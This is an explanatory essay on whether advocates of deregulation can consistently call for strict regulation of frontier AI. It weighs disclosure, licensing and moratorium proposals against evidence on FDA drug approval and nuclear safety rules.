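# Regulating AI strictly while deregulating elsewhere: the case for an exception and the case against it

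## What the position is and who holds it

AI exceptionalism is the view that governments should regulate advanced artificial intelligence strictly while loosening most other regulation. Lawyers use the term in other senses, and people who hold the view seldom call it that. Most of them belong to at least one of three overlapping groups: libertarians, who want the state to do little; rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and the dangers of AI; and effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. People in these groups often say that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) causes more deaths than it prevents. The same person may also say that no company should build a much more powerful AI without permission, or that no company should build one at all.

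Critics call this position special pleading, meaning that its holders claim an exception to their own rule without naming a relevant difference that they would also accept as grounds for an exception in other cases. Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on why they object to ordinary regulation and how strictly they want to regulate AI.

### The complaint against ordinary regulation

A government can deal with a dangerous product before it does harm or afterwards. Under approval regulation, nobody may sell or use the product until an agency has judged it safe enough. Under liability, the seller doesn't need approval first, but people who are harmed can sue. Critics of regulation mostly object to approval. They say that getting a drug past the FDA costs about a billion dollars, so useful medicines come late or never, and that zoning boards raise rents by refusing new homes. They also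 say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept American reactors safe since 1975 largely by making new ones almost impossible to build.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, strongly criticized the FDA's strictness in *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab* (2021). He wrote that anyone given control of the lever that sets how strict the agency is should push it as far toward "LESS" as it will go. He thought officials delay drugs because of public pressure, not because they are stupid. The public demands that they be punished when a bad drug gets through and hardly notices when a good one arrives years late.

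Two years later, in *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"* (2023), he still declined to endorse abolition. Without the agency, he pointed out, nobody could make drug companies run large trials or hand over all their data, and the rules on what insurers must cover would stop working. He was willing to support modest changes. Companies could sell synthetic chemicals as supplements, as they already do with natural ones, and the FDA could create a class of "experimental" drugs that it tests for safety but not for whether they work. Any argument that Alexander contradicts himself has to be based on this milder position, which keeps both a regulator and safety testing.

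Yudkowsky's version depends more on whom a product harms than on any particular agency. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he counts himself among the old-school libertarians who grew up on Robert Heinlein's novels. He recalls concluding from a quotation in childhood that all government rests on violence, and he cites bans on new housing, which drive up rents, as an example of bad law. By default, he considers a product that endangers only customers who know the risks a matter between them and the company. A product that harms bystanders, as cigarettes do through their smoke, is a matter for a city or a country. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity and that its price leaves out. Yudkowsky considers a product that kills people on the other side of the planet a matter for treaties.

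Zvi Mowshowitz, author of a long-running newsletter on AI, is perhaps the clearest example of someone working on both halves of this position. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he discusses pausing AI as well as his think tank's interest in shipping law, environmental review and housing. In 2023 he described the best arrangement as more progress nearly everywhere, with a careful and narrow exception to guard against extinction. He also said that if society had only one dial for progress, covering AI along with everything else, he would still turn it up as far as it would realistically go, because a more prosperous society would make better decisions, including about AI. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, likewise holds that one can be an accelerationist about housing and healthcare and still worry about AI.

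### Disclosure, licensing and a halt

The worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The risk depends on whether developers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Yudkowsky expects companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to align it, and expects it to kill everyone. Others who want regulation think the danger is much lower.

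Their demands vary even more than their estimates do, ranging from paperwork to airstrikes, though nearly all concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Much of the dispute over hypocrisy comes from treating these different demands as if they were the same.

The mildest demand is disclosure. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander found much the same duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. The biggest companies must publish a document setting out what their models may and may not do, publish a safety policy, and not retaliate against employees who report breaches of that policy. They should also test whether a model can attack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if it can.

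Alexander estimated the cost of this. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at the laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested about 1%. That figure is a rough estimate from private conversations, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for disclosure to be comparable to the approval process for a new drug.

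In the same essay, he grants that stories about regulation stifling progress are "often true" and gives an example involving AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires institutions that use AI in decisions about people to carry out yearly assessments for "algorithmic discrimination", notify everyone affected and offer appeals. Alexander expects the burden to fall on small businesses and nonprofits, some of which may give up on AI altogether. The exception he wants covers catastrophic danger from the most powerful models, so the general case for deregulation still applies to software that sorts job applications.

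Licensing is much stronger. A company needs an agency's permission before it trains or releases a model, as in the FDA's form of approval regulation. California's SB 1047 moved towards licensing but stopped short of it. Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024) describes the bill as requiring the makers of the largest models to take steps to guarantee the models' safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against licensing, because it would regulate AI through the same kind of approval that Alexander wants to weaken in medicine.

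In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an enforced, indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI. They would cap the computing power allowed for training and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He considered exempting systems trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

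His 2026 essay makes substantially the same proposal. The chips would sit in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and the law would set its limit well below the point where superintelligence might begin. Most of the essay is about force, which he accepts that a ban requires. He wants the force to be lawful, meaning that people can learn the rule and avoid the punishment, and to apply everywhere, since a data centre in another country could be just as deadly. He would allow a conventional airstrike only if a state defied the ban and diplomacy failed.

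Licensing also differs from a halt in that an agency would presumably approve careful companies and reject careless ones. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the field and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but said that the law should treat all the companies the same.

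Some people who want a halt want a different kind from his. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. The physicist Max Tegmark, debating Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, defended a moratorium that would last until there is broad scientific consensus and public support for going ahead. Ball, whose own bill would impose disclosure duties, argued against him and for experiment and competition. When effective altruists held a debate on pausing AI in 2023, everyone in it thought AI was dangerous, but by Alexander's account in *Pause For Thought* (2023) they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. They roughly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, and would leave smaller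 ones alone or put them before an agency like the FDA. A single proposal can therefore combine different strengths of regulation. It also seems clear that believing AI is dangerous does not by itself settle how much regulation to want.

People can agree with Yudkowsky's policy without sharing his confidence that AI will cause extinction. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a reply to his essay, takes his proposal as given and argues that legislators will never enact it without a movement that threatens their seats. Its author is much less sure than Yudkowsky that extinction will happen.

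### How a libertarian arrives at regulation

Some libertarians who campaign for AI regulation because they fear extinction divide the campaign into three groups. The largest is probably non-libertarians, who are liberals or have no strong politics and tend to be somewhat more hopeful about how things will turn out. The second is libertarians, who are often technical researchers first and policy advocates second, and who tend to be gloomier. Yudkowsky gets his own category because his demand is so specific and so often misquoted. This division is based on acquaintance rather than a survey, but it suggests that the inconsistency, if there is one, belongs to a minority of the campaign, since a liberal who is content with the FDA and wants something similar for AI is being consistent.

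Libertarians who favor strict regulation of AI but deregulation elsewhere begin their explanation by asking why people object to regulation. Some object on principle, because they believe the state has no right to override what people choose to do with their own lives and property, whatever the results. Others object because they have noticed that regulations tend to have side effects worse than the problem, and above all that they slow down technology and economic growth.

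This second kind of libertarian can easily come to support strict regulation of AI. The usual problem with regulation is that it makes everything take longer, but slowing a technology is bad only if the technology is good. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a decade or two will want the delay. They can still think that official safety tests would fail to catch a dangerous superintelligence and that a law's effects are hard to predict from its intentions, because they want regulation only to give researchers time in which they might solve alignment.

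This seems to me the limit of the explanation as a general defence, because it doesn't address the objection of a libertarian who objects on principle.

This reasoning does not answer the libertarian who objects to regulation on principle. Answering that objection requires an argument that building the AI violates other people's rights, and Yudkowsky's remark about products that kill people on the other side of the planet is at most the start of one.

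For a libertarian who judges policies by their consequences, the case for regulating AI depends on the probabilities. Suppose that without intervention, advanced AI arrives in ten years, with a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a good future. Government action delays it by another ten years and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 80%, but if someone does align an AI under those conditions, there is a 75% chance that an authoritarian state controls it. The chance of a good future is then a quarter of 20%, or 5%, half of what it was without intervention. A libertarian who believed these figures would oppose the regulation, even though it makes aligning AI more likely.

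The pessimism of libertarians who call for AI regulation may be a selection effect known as Berkson's bias. People call for regulation when their fear of AI and their tolerance for regulation are together high enough. If each is scored from 0 to 10 and people speak up once the total passes 12, someone with a tolerance of 9 needs a fear of only a little over 3, while a libertarian with a tolerance of 3 needs a fear of more than 9. The libertarians who speak up will then look unusually pessimistic, even if libertarians in general are no more worried than anyone else. We therefore cannot infer from their pessimism that distrust of government gives people a clearer view of AI, or that these libertarians are exaggerating.

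### When an exception is special pleading

An exception to a rule is respectable if it follows from a reason that its defender would honour elsewhere. For AI that gives a test with three steps:

1. Name the property that justifies the exception.
2. Show that AI has it and that drugs, houses and reactors lack it.
3. Accept the result wherever else the property turns up.

"It could kill people" fails at the second step, since drugs kill people too. "It could kill people who never agreed to the risk" separates AI from most medicines, but a reactor accident can also harm the neighbours, so anyone who relies on this property must explain their position on nuclear power. "It could kill everyone" better distinguishes AI from all three. At the third step, though, anyone who uses it must be willing to regulate an engineered pathogen just as strictly if it could do the same, even if the scientists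 who want to make it have excellent motives.

A position that passes the test is consistent, but it may still be wrong. AI might not have the property, or the property might matter less than its defenders suppose. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes roughly the second objection. It says many effective altruists think the link to extinction means that the tools that work for housing or medicine don't work for AI. It argues that governments should be deeply reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on people alive today for such speculative benefits. The property must also be enough to justify the particular policy proposed. A small chance of catastrophe might be ample reason to make companies publish their safety tests but a poor reason to bomb a data centre.

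Another difficulty is that the case against the FDA is partly about officials, and an AI agency would have officials too. If Alexander is right that the public punishes regulators for the harm they let through but not for the good they hold up, whoever licensed AI models would face the same pressure. Someone who fears extinction may welcome that bias, since it tends towards delay, but they then have to explain why the delays would fall on the dangerous models rather than the harmless ones.

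## Drug approval: the case that it costs lives

Economists made Alexander's point about blame decades before he did, and they have developed it most fully for drugs. An agency reviewing a new drug can wrongly approve one that is harmful or useless, or wrongly block or delay one that would have helped. Either mistake can kill people, but officials rarely get into trouble for blocking or delaying a good drug.

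### Why officials prefer to wait

Suppose an FDA reviewer approves a drug that turns out to damage the heart. The victims can be identified, their doctors know what they took, and a reporter or a congressional committee can trace the deaths to the approval. Now suppose the reviewer instead requests another trial of a drug that turns out to work. During the trial, people keep dying of the disease it treats. No death certificate lists a missing drug as the cause, and no family can know whether the drug would have saved their relative.

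*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of an invented boy, Tommy, whom a bad drug makes ill. Television crews film him in his hospital bed, and when he dies they interview his parents. People who die waiting for a good drug lie in what the economist Alex Tabarrok, in the Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), calls an "invisible graveyard". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, as saying he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. He said the hearings criticizing approvals were too numerous to count.

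A reviewer who is unsure therefore has a personal reason to ask for more data, even when waiting will probably cause more deaths than it prevents. Companies learn what reviewers ask for, so they plan bigger trials from the start and drop drugs that wouldn't repay the expense. The agency has no record of rejecting those drugs.

Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, but the agency holds it back for two years while the company runs another trial. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the drug has a hidden side effect that would make it kill 5,000 more people a year than it saves, and that without the trial doctors would need two years to notice and stop prescribing it. With these invented numbers, the trial prevents an expected 500 deaths (5% of 10,000), while the delay causes an expected 19,000 (95% of 20,000). The trial would break even only if the chance of the hidden side effect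 were about two in three.

The answer depends heavily on the drug. If it would save only 100 lives a year, 190 people die because of the delay, and the trial still prevents 500 deaths. Few new drugs save close to 10,000 people a year. The example also assumes that everybody knows how well the drug works before the trial, when finding that out is one of the trial's purposes.

Published calculations can have the same weakness. Cancer researchers cited by *Reason* magazine calculated that delaying a lung cancer drug with a 1% cure rate by five years would lose 282,000 life-years, while stricter trial rules would save 16. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who defended the FDA at Science-Based Medicine in May 2026, calls this a thought experiment. He has a point, since the researchers assumed the cure rate.

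The harm from waiting for approval was unusually easy to see in the early months of COVID-19. Alexander says in *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab* that American laboratories had working tests, but the FDA forbade them to use any it had not authorised. By 1 March 2020 the United States had run 459 tests, while South Korea had tested 65,000 people. It is much harder to say how many deaths faster testing would have prevented.

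### What the studies found

Until 1962, American companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. That year Congress also made them prove that it worked. In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the new law's effect. He built a statistical model that closely matched the number of new drugs up to 1962, then used it to estimate how many would have followed without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the model predicted 41 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

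Fewer drugs could benefit consumers if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman therefore compared consumers' gains from buying fewer ineffective drugs with their losses from effective drugs that never arrived, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law and the way the FDA enforced it had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the incidence of ineffective ones, at a net cost of $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

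Peltzman's study has a weakness: it compares one country before and after a single date, so it attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. A good deal probably did change. The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative taken during pregnancy left thousands of babies with malformed limbs, and this would surely have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did. His finding about ineffective drugs matters more than the raw count of new drugs, because if the law had mostly screened out ineffective drugs, the remaining ones should have been better on average.

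*Peltzman Revisited* applies the approach to two later episodes in which rules were loosened. After Congress renewed the fees for reviewing generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that easier entry for generics discouraged some innovation, but that the gain to consumers was larger. It also estimates that approving COVID-19 vaccines quickly in 2020 had an unprecedented net benefit.

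Another way to judge the FDA is to ask how many mistakes it should make. By convention, a trial succeeds only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing a result at least as good. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) looked for the threshold that would minimise total harm to patients with each disease they studied.

They scored the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American figures for deaths and disability. They used this score as the harm to each patient when the agency rejects a drug that works. For the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects, they used 0.07 for every disease, which is the average harm from medical treatment. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer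 rejecting a good drug is somewhat less bad than approving a useless one. They assumed that every drug had an even chance of working and added the harm done during the trial itself, including the delay that each extra participant causes. Then they computed the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | US cases, 2010 | Severity | Threshold that minimises harm |
|---|---|---|---|
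| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures for the two extremes: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

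Alexander reads this work as finding the FDA much too conservative overall and perhaps slightly too aggressive in "a tiny few" categories. He is right by a count of diseases, since 20 of the 25 in the 2015 figures call for a looser threshold than 2.5%. But the other five, which are diabetes, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer, account for about three quarters of all the cases. "Push the lever towards LESS" is good advice for pancreatic cancer, but the best threshold for diabetes under the same model would roughly halve the number of useless drugs approved.

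The model also assumes that half of the drugs that reach a final trial work. If fewer do, the best threshold becomes stricter for every disease. The model counts only health, so it leaves out the main complaint about aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that prompted Alexander's essay, which was that the drug cost $50,000 a year per patient and may not have worked.

The third body of evidence concerns the speed of drug reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster reviews of their applications. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000. The upper limit on losses assumes that the fees were responsible for every drug approved in the years studied and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and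 that none of those drugs helped anyone.

The harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market, so it is less generous to the FDA's defenders than it sounds. The life-years gained were converted from estimated economic benefits, not counted from patients. Gorski suspects that the comparison rests on correlation rather than causation, and he cites other studies that link faster approval with more adverse reactions, though he concedes that those results are mixed. Still, the estimated benefit is at least three times the estimated harm, and it came from hiring people to read applications sooner, which a strict regulator could do as well as a lax one.

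### Omegaven

Some babies cannot digest food and have to be fed through a vein. The standard American fluid used soybean oil as its fat, and many of the babies who depended on it developed liver disease, which killed some of them. European hospitals had Omegaven, a fluid made with fish oil. In 2004 Boston Children's Hospital gave it to a baby who was dying of liver disease, and he recovered. The FDA approved it in 2018.

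Yudkowsky made the wait a central case in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, and in 2021 Alexander told the story as a typical example of the FDA letting people die. He soon had to correct it in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, which relies on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist who did most to get Omegaven approved. Her account is fairly favourable to the FDA. Within 48 hours, the agency granted her first request to import the fluid. It later let the hospital use Omegaven as part of a study and helped to pay for a small trial. Journals and funding bodies turned her away, and the manufacturer, Fresenius, did not apply for approval until 2012 because it saw no profit in a cheap treatment for a rare condition.

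The blogger Kevin Drum objected that the story could hardly be an indictment of the FDA, since the agency was one of the heroine's few allies. In his reply, *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*, Alexander cut his estimate of the delay from twenty years to between five and ten but kept his conclusion. He asked readers to imagine a False Data Administration that must approve every news article, in a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. Its staff might be kind and efficient, and might even help a reporter through the paperwork for a story about lead in a city's water, but children would still drink the lead for ten years. Alexander objects to the job Congress gave the FDA, and says the staff mostly do it well.

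The evidence for Omegaven is good but weaker than the story suggests. The FDA (2018) approved it based on two studies that compared treated babies with records of earlier patients, and said neither study could show whether Omegaven was better than soybean oil. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* cites a comparison in which the liver condition reversed in 75% of babies who switched to fish oil and 6% of those who did not. The paper still does not recommend the fluid for babies without liver disease.

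So Omegaven is a much better example of an approval process so expensive that the owner of a useful product does not apply than of a frightened official refusing to approve one. Daniel Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, model this sort of situation, where a company knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides whether to submit it. The number of good drugs that patients miss then depends on the costs companies face as well as on how cautious the reviewers are.

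### What the agency's defenders say

Thalidomide is the traditional example used to defend the FDA. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer there, kept asking the manufacturer for more data, and the United States largely escaped the disaster. The Cato Institute (2024) replies that the agency had not rejected the drug and was still reviewing it when the harm came to light abroad. Cato also quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The correction is fair, but it slightly strengthens the case for delay, because the agency's slowness largely protected American children while Europeans took the drug. Delay protects a country in this way only if other countries use the drug first.

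Gorski's own defence of the FDA is mainly that it's hard to know whether a drug works. He credits the 1962 law with helping to make the randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to a drug or a comparison, the standard of proof in medicine. Restaurant ratings work because diners can tell whether a meal was good, but patients often can't tell whether a pill worked, since they might have recovered anyway or felt better only because they expected to. Insurers can't replace the agency by deciding which drugs to pay for, because those decisions rely on the same trials. In reply to those who expect private certifiers to replace the FDA, he says that none had taken on that role by 1901, when contaminated antitoxin and vaccine killed 22 children.

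It is a strong argument against abolition, which the articles he was responding to proposed. It has little force against Alexander's position, since he agrees with most of it. In *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"* he imagines a company that blends whatever is in its fridge, runs a rigged study and sells the result as an Alzheimer's cure for $50, while a real cure sells for $10,000. He expects many doctors to prescribe whichever has the more attractive sales reps.

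Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, offers a further defence in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's authority rests on its reputation among doctors, companies and the public, and that officials guard that reputation carefully. A reputation for strictness also helps good drugs reach patients, because a doctor who trusts the agency's approval can prescribe a new drug without first studying the trials. A critic can still read Carpenter's argument as one more account of officials protecting themselves. Alexander calls social trust "a valuable resource" and objects to what the agency does to protect it.

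### Reform short of abolition

Alexander's most practical idea is to break approval into parts. At present, one decision makes a drug legal to prescribe, often obliges insurers to pay for it, and puts the agency's reputation at risk. He would have the FDA award stars instead. Leading specialists might be allowed to prescribe a drug with two stars, which is almost certainly safe but may not work, while ordinary doctors could prescribe one with three. Companies could advertise a drug with four stars, and insurers would have to pay for one with five. The FDA could then let desperate patients have a drug without vouching for it, which should make reviewers less afraid of approving a drug by mistake.

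Alexander's proposals to allow synthetic supplements and a class of "experimental" drugs work in a similar way. He points out that more than half of Americans take supplements and very few come to harm. He also admits that nobody can agree on which supplements work, as Gorski would predict for products that don't need proof that they work. Early access can also prevent researchers from gathering that proof. A trial of Omegaven in Hong Kong broke down when parents worked out what was going on and demanded the fish oil for their babies. *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA* argues that Alexander is too timid and that the agency should lose its regulatory powers.

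The FDA is faster than its critics suggest. It has four programmes for speeding up important drugs, and Hwang (2026), in testimony to the House of Representatives, reported that 70% of the novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had not yet won approval in any other country. This counters the criticism that Americans wait longer than everyone else, but it doesn't show that the wait is the right length, because foreign regulators face the same incentives.

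In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, aiming to cut reviews from ten or twelve months to one or two. It has also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew, so a company with good earlier evidence might need a smaller trial. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the guidance because it treats prior knowledge as information that a company must set out openly rather than as personal belief. Officials must still decide separately how many useless drugs to accept in return for a cure for pancreatic cancer, and they will face the same hearings if that decision goes wrong.

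The critics' calculation depends on a drug's harm being limited and falling on people who chose to take it. In the invented example, the wrongly approved drug killed 10,000 patients who had chosen the treatment, and the deaths stopped there because doctors noticed the harm and could stop prescribing. Most medicines are like that. Thalidomide was only partly so, because the children it injured had not consented, but doctors could see the injuries and withdraw the drug. Where users consent and the harm is limited and visible, the evidence gives good reason to think that demanding more proof before approval can cause more deaths than it prevents, especially for deadly diseases with no treatment. A critic of the FDA can accept this and still want approval rules for an AI system whose harms might be neither limited nor visible in time.

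## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons as opposite lessons

The argument from consent used against the FDA is weak against nuclear regulators, because people who live near a reactor haven't agreed to its risks the way a patient agrees to take a drug. Critics of regulation still treat civil nuclear power as one of their best examples. They say that rules meant to protect neighbours from very small harms kept countries burning coal, which kills far more of the people living near it. Those who want strict rules for AI point instead to the treaties and inspections that have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine countries. Which example is the better guide depends largely on whether AI is more like a reactor or a bomb.

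### The dose model and ALARA

High doses of radiation cause cancer. Among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, the extra risk is proportional to the dose down to roughly 10,000 millirem. Below that, nobody can reliably separate any cancers that radiation causes from the many that people would get anyway, so regulators have to make an assumption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down, so any dose above zero carries some risk.

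American law caps the radiation dose from a nuclear plant to any member of the public at 100 millirem a year. The average American gets about 620 millirem a year from natural and human-made sources, and 3.5 from one flight across the country, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), an operator already below the cap must keep cutting doses wherever that is reasonable. The ALARA target for radioactive wastewater is 3 millirem a year.

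Together, the two ideas provide no natural point at which to stop reducing doses. The NRC calculates that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If the added risk is proportional to dose, 25 millirem adds about 0.09 percentage points and 3 millirem adds about 0.01. Among 1,000 people who spent their whole lives at the plant's fence, cutting the dose from 25 millirem to 3 would prevent 0.77 deaths, and cutting it again from 3 to 1 would prevent 0.07. Because each further cut still has some benefit, an operator can justify stopping only by arguing that the next cut isn't "reasonably" achievable.

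In principle, keeping doses as low as is reasonable means weighing costs against benefits, and the NRC publishes a dollar value for avoiding a given dose. Operators vary widely in what they will spend, but the agency finds that they generally spend well above that figure. It concedes that they have often had to cut doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, says that in practice people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost".

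Some of those cuts may do harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective gear in an area with airborne radioactive material. The gear slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could be worse than a low dose of radiation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies, in McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), that ALARA already allows such trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it instead of dropping it.

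Jack Devanney, an engineer, goes further in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, arguing that "reasonable" came to mean whatever the industry could afford. If reactors produce power more cheaply than coal plants, the industry can afford another safety measure, so better engineering never makes the power cheaper. This could explain why nuclear costs rose to the level of the competition, but not why many American plants ended up costing far more than that.

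ALARA in the strict sense also seems to have cost too little to stop the industry. The NRC estimates that its proposal to drop the rule, along with related changes, would save the industry $9.53 million a year, while a single new plant can cost more than $30 billion. The estimate excludes effects the agency couldn't quantify, but they would have to be enormous to matter on that scale. If regulation made reactors unaffordable, the rules meant to prevent accidents were probably the main reason, especially the way they changed.

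### Why American reactors became so expensive

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared construction costs in seven countries using overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest. American reactors still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 had a median cost nearly three times that of reactors completed before it. Costs rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea, so reactors don't have to become more expensive as a country builds more of them. Overnight cost probably understates the American problem, because a plant that sits unfinished for years runs up interest.

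The comparison doesn't show that safety rules caused the difference. South Korea also had a steady programme of similar plants, while American utilities ordered many different designs from different builders. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks American plants into their components and identifies what drove the cost of each. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, not from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work the industry had expected in the same time.

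The study also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although practice should have made them cheaper. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* therefore describes safety rules as one of several causes.

I don't think any single percentage for the share due to regulation would be very meaningful. A rule that requires more inspections appears in the accounts as more supervision, and a rule that changes halfway through a project leaves workers idle, which appears as low productivity. But a badly managed site will have idle workers and too many supervisors under any rules. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* says the effects of regulation and bad management are hard to disentangle, even though Cato is a libertarian think tank that could be expected to blame the government. In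 the worst cases, it says, builders had to redo finished work to meet new standards. It also points out that some of the rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned through a room of cables.

### Deaths from the coal burned instead

Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity that reactors generated, and multiplied that amount of electricity by the deaths that pollution from those fuels causes per unit. They estimated that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths over the same period. Even a large error in either number would leave nuclear power much safer than coal.

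Existing reactors prevented these deaths, but the complaint is about reactors that nobody built. Makarin, Qian and Wang come closer to measuring the effect of their absence by comparing the growth of nuclear power before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. The American figure needs some caution because utilities there had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, so much of it depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without Chernobyl. They also attribute part of the slowdown to political pressure from the fossil fuel industry, which isn't the same as excessive caution by a safety agency.

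Germany provides cleaner evidence, since its government closed reactors that were already running. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government shut down several immediately and scheduled the rest for closure. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to model how German power stations would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports mostly filled the gap. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from around 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but deaths still made up most of it. These closures were political, so they are better evidence about public fear than about ALARA. But they show that a government can kill people by being too careful with a technology whose accidents are frightening and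 rare.

### American reform at the end of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to reconsider both the dose model and ALARA. The agency kept the model, saying that no agreed alternative was ready, but in July 2026 it proposed removing ALARA. The cap on public doses would stay at 100 millirem a year. Operators could weigh the cost of reducing a dose between 25 and 100 millirem against the benefit, and they would not have to reduce a dose below 25. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to putting a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit.

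The agency expected to finish that rule within months, and the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. Critics worry most about workers, who may legally receive 5,000 millirem a year but have received far less under ALARA. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist, told Pappas that a worker who received the full amount every year would face an additional lifetime cancer risk of 20% under the linear model.

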